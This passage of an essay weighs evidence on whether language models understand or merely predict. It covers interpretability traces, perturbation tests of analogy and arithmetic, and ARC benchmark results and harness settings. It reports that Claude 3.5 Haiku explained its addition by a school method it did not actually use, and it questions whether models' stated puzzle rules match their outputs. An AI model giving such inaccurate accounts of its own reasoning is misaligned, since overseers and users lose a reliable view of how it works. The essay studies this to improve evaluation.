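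To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. It had presumably learned that explanation from people, but learned to add by a different method. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what happened inside it.

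These cases are impressive but selective. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the second network imitates the model imperfectly. In their July 2026 review, Keller and Eisenmann count multi-step reasoning circuits among the field's successes but say such methods are still far from explaining everything language models do.

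### How good a model

In her newsletter essays, Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, who ranks internal models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table, which covers a fixed list of questions, ranks lowest. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that. Only a simulator that includes the forces can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

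Mitchell puts the place-name findings at the level of maps. She thinks language models' ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, and she knows of little evidence for detailed simulators. In February 2025 she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models. Anthropic's tracing results, published a month later, strengthen the case that the model really uses internal steps, but an intermediate step such as "Texas" is much simpler than a simulator.

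The addition network fully meets the standard of *understanding as having a model*, within a very small world. The Othello network meets it for the position on the board, but its model of how moves change that position is piecemeal. The shortest-route taxi model barely meets it, despite its excellent predictions. So the strong claim that prediction can yield only surface statistics is false. Dragonevskiy also takes the Othello work to suggest this. Sutskever's claim that predicting well enough requires a model of the world is too strong if "well enough" means a low error on ordinary examples, since the taxi and orbit networks achieved that without a good model of their worlds.

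Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because our working memory is small, we think slowly, and our surroundings keep changing, so we can't rely on an enormous stock of special rules as a large network might. She suggests that machines may need similar constraints. Two of the experiments support her. The addition network stopped using its memorised table when training favoured small weights, and the orbit network learned to use forces when its input was limited to the recent past. The taxi results also fit her view, since the model trained on more varied trips handled unexpected changes far better. This encourages those who think prediction can lead to understanding, because developers can add constraints and variety while still training models to predict. But a large language model has room for both general methods and a vast number of special rules, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used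 both when it named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

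## Changing the question to see whether the answer survives, 2023 to 2026

Looking inside a large language model is slow and so far explains only some of its answers. Researchers can also study a system's method from the outside, by changing a question in a way that wouldn't matter to someone using the intended method and checking whether the answers stay right. Psychologists rely on this approach with animals and infants, who can't describe their own thinking, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt it.

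### Clever Hans

Mitchell's cautionary example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* is Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904 as "the first thinking animal". He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed to do sums, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away. An official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

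The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner's face, neither of which has anything to do with arithmetic. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the face was hidden. He had been watching for slight changes of expression and stopping his tapping when he saw them. The questioners didn't know they were making these changes, and Pfungst couldn't fully suppress his own even when he tried.

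Pfungst needed conditions in which a horse that could calculate would behave differently from one that could read faces. More sums would not have exposed the difference, because both horses would have got them right. He also found that Hans had a real ability, but it was reading faces rather than the arithmetic people had credited him with.

### Six principles for testing machines

Mitchell drew on this case in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, and Mitchell set out the same principles in AI Magazine in 2026. She complains that most AI benchmarks lack *construct validity*, meaning that a score on the test doesn't predict the wider ability the test is supposed to measure. Her six principles are:

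1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing. What looks like a smile on a monkey is a sign of terror.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to check whether some other strategy could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether the ability is robust and carries over to new cases.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers, not only about how many are right.
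5. Distinguish competence from performance. An infant may know that a hidden toy still exists but forget to look for it.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

To illustrate the second principle, Mitchell describes a long dispute about infants. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. One puppet helped it and another pushed it down, and the babies nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced up and down at the top after being helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies' choices split evenly. The lead researcher of the original study replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024, 37 laboratories jointly repeated the study and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is essential and regrets that it is rare in AI. She has taken part in one herself,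 about letter puzzles.

### Copycat and the letter strings

If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". One could also answer pqrd, by replacing the last letter with d, but hardly anybody does. Hofstadter invented such puzzles to study analogy with very little background knowledge involved, and he and Mitchell wrote the program Copycat to solve them.

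*ARCANA* (2026), a paper on analogy tests, describes the program's three parts: a workspace that holds the letter strings, a population of small perceptual agents, and a network of concepts called the Slipnet. The agents look for relations in the strings, such as c coming after b. When they find one, the matching concept in the Slipnet becomes active and activates related concepts, which changes what the agents look for next.

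This matters when the obvious rule fails. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Nothing comes after z, so one can't replace it with the next letter. Dropping the z gives xy, which is a poor answer. A better one is wyz. The alphabet starts with abc and ends with xyz, so one can treat xyz as a mirror image of abc. "Last letter" then becomes "first letter", "next" becomes "previous", and x changes to w. Hofstadter and Mitchell called replacing one concept with a related one *slippage*, and thought it central to how people understand new situations.

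Copycat got its concepts of "next" and "previous" from its programmers, while GPT-3 had only what it had picked up from text. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings, without any training on them. On the letter strings, they compared it with 57 of the university's undergraduates, and it beat the students' average on most types of problem. Some problems went from letters to words. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does "cold cool warm" change to? The psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy seemed to have emerged in GPT-3.

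### The same puzzle in another alphabet

The alphabet appears often in print, and puzzles like these are on the internet, so a model might do well because the strings are familiar. Hodel and West tested this in their *Response* (2023) by changing the order of the alphabet and the size of the steps, and GPT-3 did much worse.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study. One of their invented alphabets is the ordinary one with b and u exchanged, so it begins "a u c d e" and ends "s t b v w x y z". The solver sees the whole alphabet together with the puzzle. The two versions below call for the same rule:

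Ordinary alphabet: abcd → abce, so qrst → qrsu
Altered alphabet: aucd → auce, so qrst → qrsb

In the altered alphabet, b comes after t. Someone who understands the rule only needs to look at the list, while a system that relies on familiar sequences tends to answer qrsu.

Lewis and Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters in this way, and in other versions replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. They gave the puzzles to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In harder puzzles the second string also differed from the first in up to three further ways, for example by running backwards or having every letter doubled. These are the average scores over all the alphabets:

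| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

Changing the alphabet produced a clear contrast between people and models only on the simplest puzzles. People did about equally well on these with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones and worst with symbols. On the hardest puzzles the alphabet hardly mattered, because both people and models got most of them wrong.

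Lewis and Mitchell also varied another test from the 2023 study. The solver sees a grid of digits, such as a row of 2s, a row of 5s and a row of 6s with the last one missing, and has to fill the gap. GPT-4 got 81% right and people 72%. When the gap could be anywhere in the grid, people scored 77%, but GPT-4 fell to 48%. GPT-4 correctly named the gap's position in all nine checks on a simple grid, so the drop was not simply a failure to find the gap. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, neither people nor GPT-4 did much worse.

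I suspect next-token prediction explains this odd combination. If the gap is in the bottom right corner, the missing digit comes next in the text, so a model only has to continue the text, whereas it has to go back to fill a gap in the middle. Replacing the digits with symbols doesn't change where the gap is.

The third test used short stories. In one, a hungry mule sees some pears he can't reach and suspects they are rotten. The solver has to say which of two other stories has the same chain of causes. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found no such effect of order in people.

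### The reply about counting

The psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu had answered an earlier version of these criticisms in April 2024, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a model has to turn letters into positions in an unfamiliar list. Language models are known to count badly, so a failure might come from the counting rather than the analogy.

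They used a thoroughly scrambled alphabet. Its first nine letters are "x y l k w b f z t", and its 13th to 18th are "q a h v g m".

If qahv changes to qahm, what does kwbf change to? In this list, v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves forward two places. f is 7th and t is 9th, so kwbf changes to kwbt.

Webb and colleagues gave such puzzles to nearly 200 people, to GPT-4, and to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. Plain GPT-4 did much worse than people. The version that could run programs did about as well as people, solving 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. Nobody told it to use a program or mentioned letter positions. It typically wrote a few lines of code to look up each letter's position, worked out the rule from those numbers, and explained it correctly. It did just as well with a second scrambled alphabet created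 for the test.

In 46% of its errors, GPT-4 had applied another rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping two letters where the intended rule was to sort them. Lewis and Mitchell had reported the same for 39% of people's errors. On one type of puzzle, GPT-4 got 9 out of 10 wrong, and in those cases it hadn't used code to measure the steps.

This reply is good, and it applies Mitchell's fifth principle to her own experiment. A model that identifies the rule but loses its place in a list has a different problem from one that can't identify the rule. But I don't think counting explains everything. The simplest puzzles require only finding a letter and reading off the next one, without counting. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly.

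### Models against eight-year-olds

If finding the next letter is hard for a model, it should be hard for young children too, since they have to find their way round the list with limited memory. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, a study that Mitchell co-wrote and that a journal published in 2026, compared 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four language models. Everyone solved five easy puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the same five in Greek letters and the same five in an invented list of symbols that began

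\* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {

In this list, if \* @ changes to \* %, then ~ $ changes to ~ {. The children knew the Greek letters and symbols as a "secret code". The share of right answers was:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

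The children scored below three of the four models in the Latin alphabet, but their scores did not fall when the alphabet changed. GPT-4o scored far above them with Latin letters and well below them with symbols. The models could apply rules that only involved repeating a symbol, which doesn't require knowing the order of the list. They had the most trouble with moving one place back or two places forward.

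Claude 3.5 could name the next or previous item about equally well in all three alphabets, but its analogies still got worse. So at least for this model, trouble finding its way around the alphabet wasn't the only problem. It seemed to have the knowledge it needed but not to use it reliably in the puzzle. Models also sometimes copied a change literally, answering "gcc" where "gii" was the natural answer. They did this in between 5% and 21% of their answers, while people never did.

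The experiment did put the models at a disadvantage. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, too few to write out any working, whereas the children could look back at the list for as long as they liked. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found a similar decline in another Llama model, whose accuracy fell as the alphabet differed more from the ordinary one.

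None of these experiments included a reasoning model. A reasoning model can number the letters before it answers, as GPT-4 could when it ran code, so I expect the leading models of late 2026 to solve nearly all the simple puzzles. But written reasoning doesn't protect against every change. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two early reasoning models on grid puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. When they made the grids larger, widened the range of values and made the descriptions of the shapes uncertain, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, and that of DeepSeek R1 from 80.6% to 23.2%. These changes also make the puzzles harder, so the drop is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. Both models are also now old.

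*An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study of the children, calls using knowledge flexibly in new situations a hallmark of human intelligence, "at least for now".

### Five small kiwis

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, an Apple study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), which used a popular benchmark of about 8,000 school arithmetic problems. In one, Sophie gets out 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62. How many balls were in the tube? The researchers turned 100 such problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that can do the sum should score equally well on every version. Google's small Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o scored 95.0% and 94.9%.

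Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted five and answered 185. Details like this lowered scores by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying the steps of similar problems from their training, where a number introduced by "but" usually has to be used in the calculation, rather than reasoning logically.

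*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems containing useless details, so the experimenters used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. Scores fell about as much as in the original study. The experimenters then used GPT-5.5 to check whether the added details were truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, the scores of all three models fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

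One approved detail said that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. One rejected detail said that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points, not three, which could change the total. The experimenters conclude that the models had mostly made a reasonable guess that somebody who mentions a number wants it used.

I find this convincing for cases like the basketball scores, but less so for all 828 rejected questions. GPT-5.5 kept the details it judged plainly irrelevant, and other models will tend to ignore those easily too. It also rejected a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 "last month", which most people would probably disregard. When the experimenters used Claude as the judge, it approved 36% of the details, while GPT-5.5 approved only 12%, so what counts as irrelevant is evidently a matter of judgement. Scores didn't fall noticeably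 on Claude's selection either, which supports the experimenters' case. Having people answer the same questions would have settled much of this.

Still, leading models working in English no longer show this weakness when the detail is clearly irrelevant. The weakness may never have been as large as Apple's figures suggested, since GPT-4o, which the original study tested, also did well on the checked questions.

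Smaller models and less common languages are another matter. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of their accuracy when a problem contained two useless details. *DAGGER* (2026), also in Bangla, gives a fall from 53.7% to 13.0% for one small model. Small reasoning models held up better but still lost between 14 and 20 points. The number of distractions matters as well. According to *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), the error rate grows roughly as

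error ∝ mᵏ

where m is the number of irrelevant details and k is larger for problems that take more steps. With k = 0.5, four times as many details would double the errors. Training on problems full of distractions made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in the training.

### Likely sentences and unlikely ones

If next-token training affects how a model works, its errors should depend on how common the right answer is in ordinary text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in "Embers of Autoregression", published in 2024. Autoregression means predicting each token from those before it. One task was to decode a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages whose wording was likely in English and only 13% of those whose wording was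 unlikely.

Bayes's rule gives a way to picture the error. Suppose the message is "fgnt", which stands for "stag", and the model's decoding is a little unreliable. It finds the letters to be a good match for "stag", with a likelihood of 0.6, and a poor match for "stay", with 0.1. But in this sort of sentence "stay" is a hundred times as common, with a prior of 0.001 against 0.00001:

stag: 0.6 × 0.00001 = 0.000006
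stay: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

The model writes "stay". This way of guessing is very useful for reading bad handwriting, and people do the same when they overlook a misprint. With a cipher it's a mistake, because the code leaves no doubt about the letter. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that GPT-4 calculates in quite this way.)

The finding may also explain some of the models' trouble with letter strings, since people write the alphabet forwards far more often than backwards. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models largely mastered the "next letter" rule after two examples in the ordinary alphabet. The "previous letter" rule was harder. After two examples, one model always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time.

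Later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which was much better at the ciphers. Its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely, so the extra training had reduced the weakness without removing it. Today's models can also write a short program that decodes unlikely messages as easily as likely ones. That makes the weakness matter less in practice, but a model working without tools may still have it.

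### When a failure counts against understanding

People also do worse when a problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Many accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly." Few would accept it if "fade quickly" were replaced with "are plastic", though the logic is equally bad. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compares such effects in people and language models. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told French schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 worked out an age from the numbers.

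The pupils who calculated the captain's age could add, and they had learned in school that every number in a problem gets used, but nobody concludes that they understood the question. We would say that they hadn't thought about what the words meant, and it seems fair to say the same of a model that subtracts small kiwis. Defenders sometimes cite human errors like this one to excuse the models. Such errors do show that a mind can fail this kind of test and still understand plenty of other things, but the model has still failed the test.

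Human scores are more useful for checking the test. If people who understand the original problem also fail the changed one, the change has probably made the problem harder, and a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks understanding. The simplest letter-string problems are therefore better evidence than the complicated ones, on which people got about a quarter right. The children's results strengthen the case, because the children did no better than most of the models on the original problems but still scored about as well on the changed ones.

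A changed problem can also demand abilities other than the one being tested. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf (2026) warns against overlooking such demands, which can hide a model's competence, and against dismissing a method merely because it isn't ours. GPT-4's use of code is acceptable on both counts. The code supplied only positions in a list, not the rule, and a child who sings the alphabet to find the letter after q gets much the same help. If a model succeeds when given a list of positions, a notepad or a reminder to check, its earlier failure was one of performance. The failure is just as real, though, for anyone who relies on the model without giving it that help.

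Hans lost all his accuracy when he couldn't see a face, but the language models lost only part of theirs. With the symbol alphabet, GPT-4o still solved almost half the puzzles, far more than guessing would give. That fits research on the inner workings of such models, which has found that a general method and plain association can both contribute to the same answer. Such brittleness is evidence that a model's ability covers fewer situations than its best score suggests. But it is poor evidence that the model has no ability at all, and a poor guide to models trained since.

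Passing a changed test is also limited evidence, because developers can train models on useless details and scrambled alphabets as easily as on the original questions. The variation then becomes another familiar kind of question. Mitchell still held in August 2026 that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A fair test of a current model would need changes it hasn't trained on, scores from people on both versions, and a chance for the model to work through the problem. The paired car wash questions of 2026 came close, because their writers changed a single fact and had people judge both versions.

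## Abstraction puzzles, 2019 to 2026: right answers and the reasons behind them

A letter-string puzzle shows one change and asks the solver to make the same change to a new string. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a much larger test on the same principle, using coloured grids instead of letters. AI systems did badly on it for five years, then reached high scores on it and on two harder successors over about the next two years. Mitchell's group has used such grids to study whether a system that produces the right answer has found the rule a person would find.

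### Chollet's grids

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few pairs of grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has three rows of three cells, all black except one grey cell in each row. In the second grid, each row is all red if its grey cell was on the left, all yellow if it was in the middle and all green if it was on the right.

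AI systems usually get the grids as text, with a number for each colour. Black is 0, red is 2, green is 3, yellow is 4 and grey is 5, so a pair from this puzzle might read, row by row:

005, 050, 500 → 333, 444, 222

Someone who has worked out the rule will turn the grid 050, 050, 005 into 444, 444, 333. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can achieve high skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from limited experience. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which a solver has to learn on the spot from a handful of examples. Chollet tried to limit the prior knowledge required to what people acquire very early, such as the ideas of objects, small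 numbers and simple shapes. He wrote 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and kept 200 secret.

### Scores on the first two versions

The best scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Language models did no better at first. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was far behind people even on easier puzzles of this kind, and that the version that accepted images was further behind still. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a score of 85%. Nobody won the prize, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to the organiser, ARC Prize (2024).

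In December 2024, Chollet and his colleagues tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 76% on its cheaper setting and 87.5% on its more expensive one, which cost close to $5,000 per puzzle. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". ARC Prize had earlier reported that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while participants in a larger study averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. So o3 did better than an average volunteer but worse than a good one. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the published puzzles. This gave it the kind of practice Chollet had hoped to make useless, though it didn't reveal the rules of the hidden puzzles.

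ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used harder rules. At least two people had solved each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues gave o3's score as 3% in their paper on the new test that May. (The o3 on sale by then was a different model from the one tested the previous December and used much less computing, so harder puzzles explain only part of the fall from 87.5%.) ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Much smaller systems had nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's competition, whose entries have to run offline, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

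### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as a test of four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, though people had solved all the games.

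In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI blamed the *harness*, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept that reasoning and had older material summarised instead of cut off, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

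ARC Prize has since tested OpenAI's models in two setups. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored at best 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Running the whole test cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter, so memory mattered much more here than effort. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It reached 100% with the adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard setup.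 Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one that counts. The standard setup is better for comparing models, since they all play under the same conditions. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because no human player forgets everything between moves except what is on a notepad. ARC Prize reports both figures, and thinks a truly general intelligence should succeed in the standard setup too.

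The test also counts actions, as a measure of how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines learned to finish the games.

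### The rule behind a right grid

All these scores record whether the answer was right. Mitchell's group wanted to know how the models reached their answers, so it used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles it had written earlier. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the group wrote them because the original puzzles might be too hard to reveal differences between systems. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. There are ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, which makes 480 tasks.

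In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The paper, which Mitchell co-authored, is one of the group's two due at NeurIPS in 2026. Each model had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers classed a rule as *intended* if it used the concept the puzzle was about, *unintended* if it fitted the examples some other way, and *incorrect* if it didn't fit them. For comparison, they used rules that people recruited online had written for the same tasks.

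One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is a single cell in the row's middle colour. A person wrote that you select the middle colour, and o3 gave the same rule in more technical words. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest. Both rules give 4 if the colours are numbered 1 4 7, but if the order is 4 1 7, the middle colour is 1 and Claude's rule still gives 4. The two rules happened to agree on the actual test grid, so Claude's answer was marked correct.

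In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a picture. Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, using the colours' code numbers to break ties. It fitted the examples but led to a wrong grid. The rule from o3, to remove everything of the smallest size, didn't fit all the examples.

With text input, o3 stated the intended rule for 73% of the grids it got right, Gemini for 72% and Claude for 80%. People did so for 91% of theirs, but that figure leaves out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. Depending on what those people had in mind, the true rate could be from 74% to 93%, and the low end is within the models' range. Most of them probably had the right idea and wrote it down badly, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

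Another weakness of the comparison is that people saw coloured pictures while the models saw numbers. A person given only the numbers might also notice that one is the second smallest. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing others' claim that high scores on the same numbers prove humanlike abstraction.

### Whether the stated rule was the one used

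Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added two numbers was false, so the rule a model states for a puzzle may not describe how it produced its answer grid.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model produced, even when the grid was wrong. It did in 98% of cases for o3, 94% for Gemini and 92% for Claude. The wrong grids are the best evidence on whether a model used the rule it stated. About half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples, and a model that had found the intended rule without stating it would probably not draw the grid that a different rule implies. Correct grids are weaker evidence, because the intended and unintended rules then give the same answer.

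Swapping the colour codes for arbitrary symbols tests the same thing without relying on a model's own reports. With ! for 0, ? for 1 and so on, the puzzle stays the same, but rules about which number is larger no longer work. On two runs through the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. Some of the loss may be because symbols are harder for a model to read in a grid. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so its success there can't have come mainly from the numbers.

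The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, the three rules a model gave for a task fell into the same category only a little over half the time. So it is misleading to say a model has or lacks the concept a puzzle needs. Across all its attempts with text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks.

### Right rule, wrong grid

In this study, the grid score measures performance, and competence means the ability to find the abstract rule. The middle-colour puzzle is a case of good performance without the competence the puzzle was meant to test. On the image version of ConceptARC, models often found the rule but produced the wrong grid.

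The table gives the share of all 480 tasks on which each model produced the right grid, and the share on which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The text figures for the rules combine the study's separate results for right and wrong grids. All the models could run short programs.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
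|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

People, who worked from images, got 73% of the grids right. The models did very badly with images by that measure, but Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it drew the right grid. It typically got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up colours. The researchers found visual errors of this sort in 77% of Gemini's answers and 49% of o3's. When o3 could run programs, its score on images rose from 6% to 29%, apparently because it could use image-processing software to find the cells.

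When the puzzles are given as text, the grid score overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, as Beger and colleagues conclude. It doesn't for Claude, which stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. Claude seems to have had more trouble applying a good rule than finding one.

### Five uses for one rule

The second paper, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, drops the stated rules and tests what else a model can do with a rule. Somebody who has understood the puzzle with the grey cells should be able to do more than colour in one new grid. The paper adds five tasks for each puzzle:

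- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one, for example from 444, 222, 333 to 050, 500, 005

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the 400 public training puzzles of the first ARC. The models produced the right grid for between 84% and 89% of them, but Gemini passed all five further tests on only 58%, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote for the study, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

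Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). To check whether different tests expose failures that repeating one test would not, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Giving it each of the five tests once more exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one kind of test five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like general unreliability, and only a small share are specific to using a rule in an unfamiliar way.

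Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the program matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time, so the model hadn't been following its own rule. But that figure is bound to be low, because a correct program won't match most wrong answers. Each test also took place in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its program. The finding shows that a model can state a rule correctly and then get a case of it wrong, which would be odd if it understood the rule.

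The study's biggest omission is a human comparison. The group kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could draw the right grid, but nobody took all five tests, and most people can't write a program. The models also mostly ran with little reasoning effort. So the low scores show that these models use rules unreliably, but not how much more reliably people would use them.

### Whether an unintended rule is a worse one

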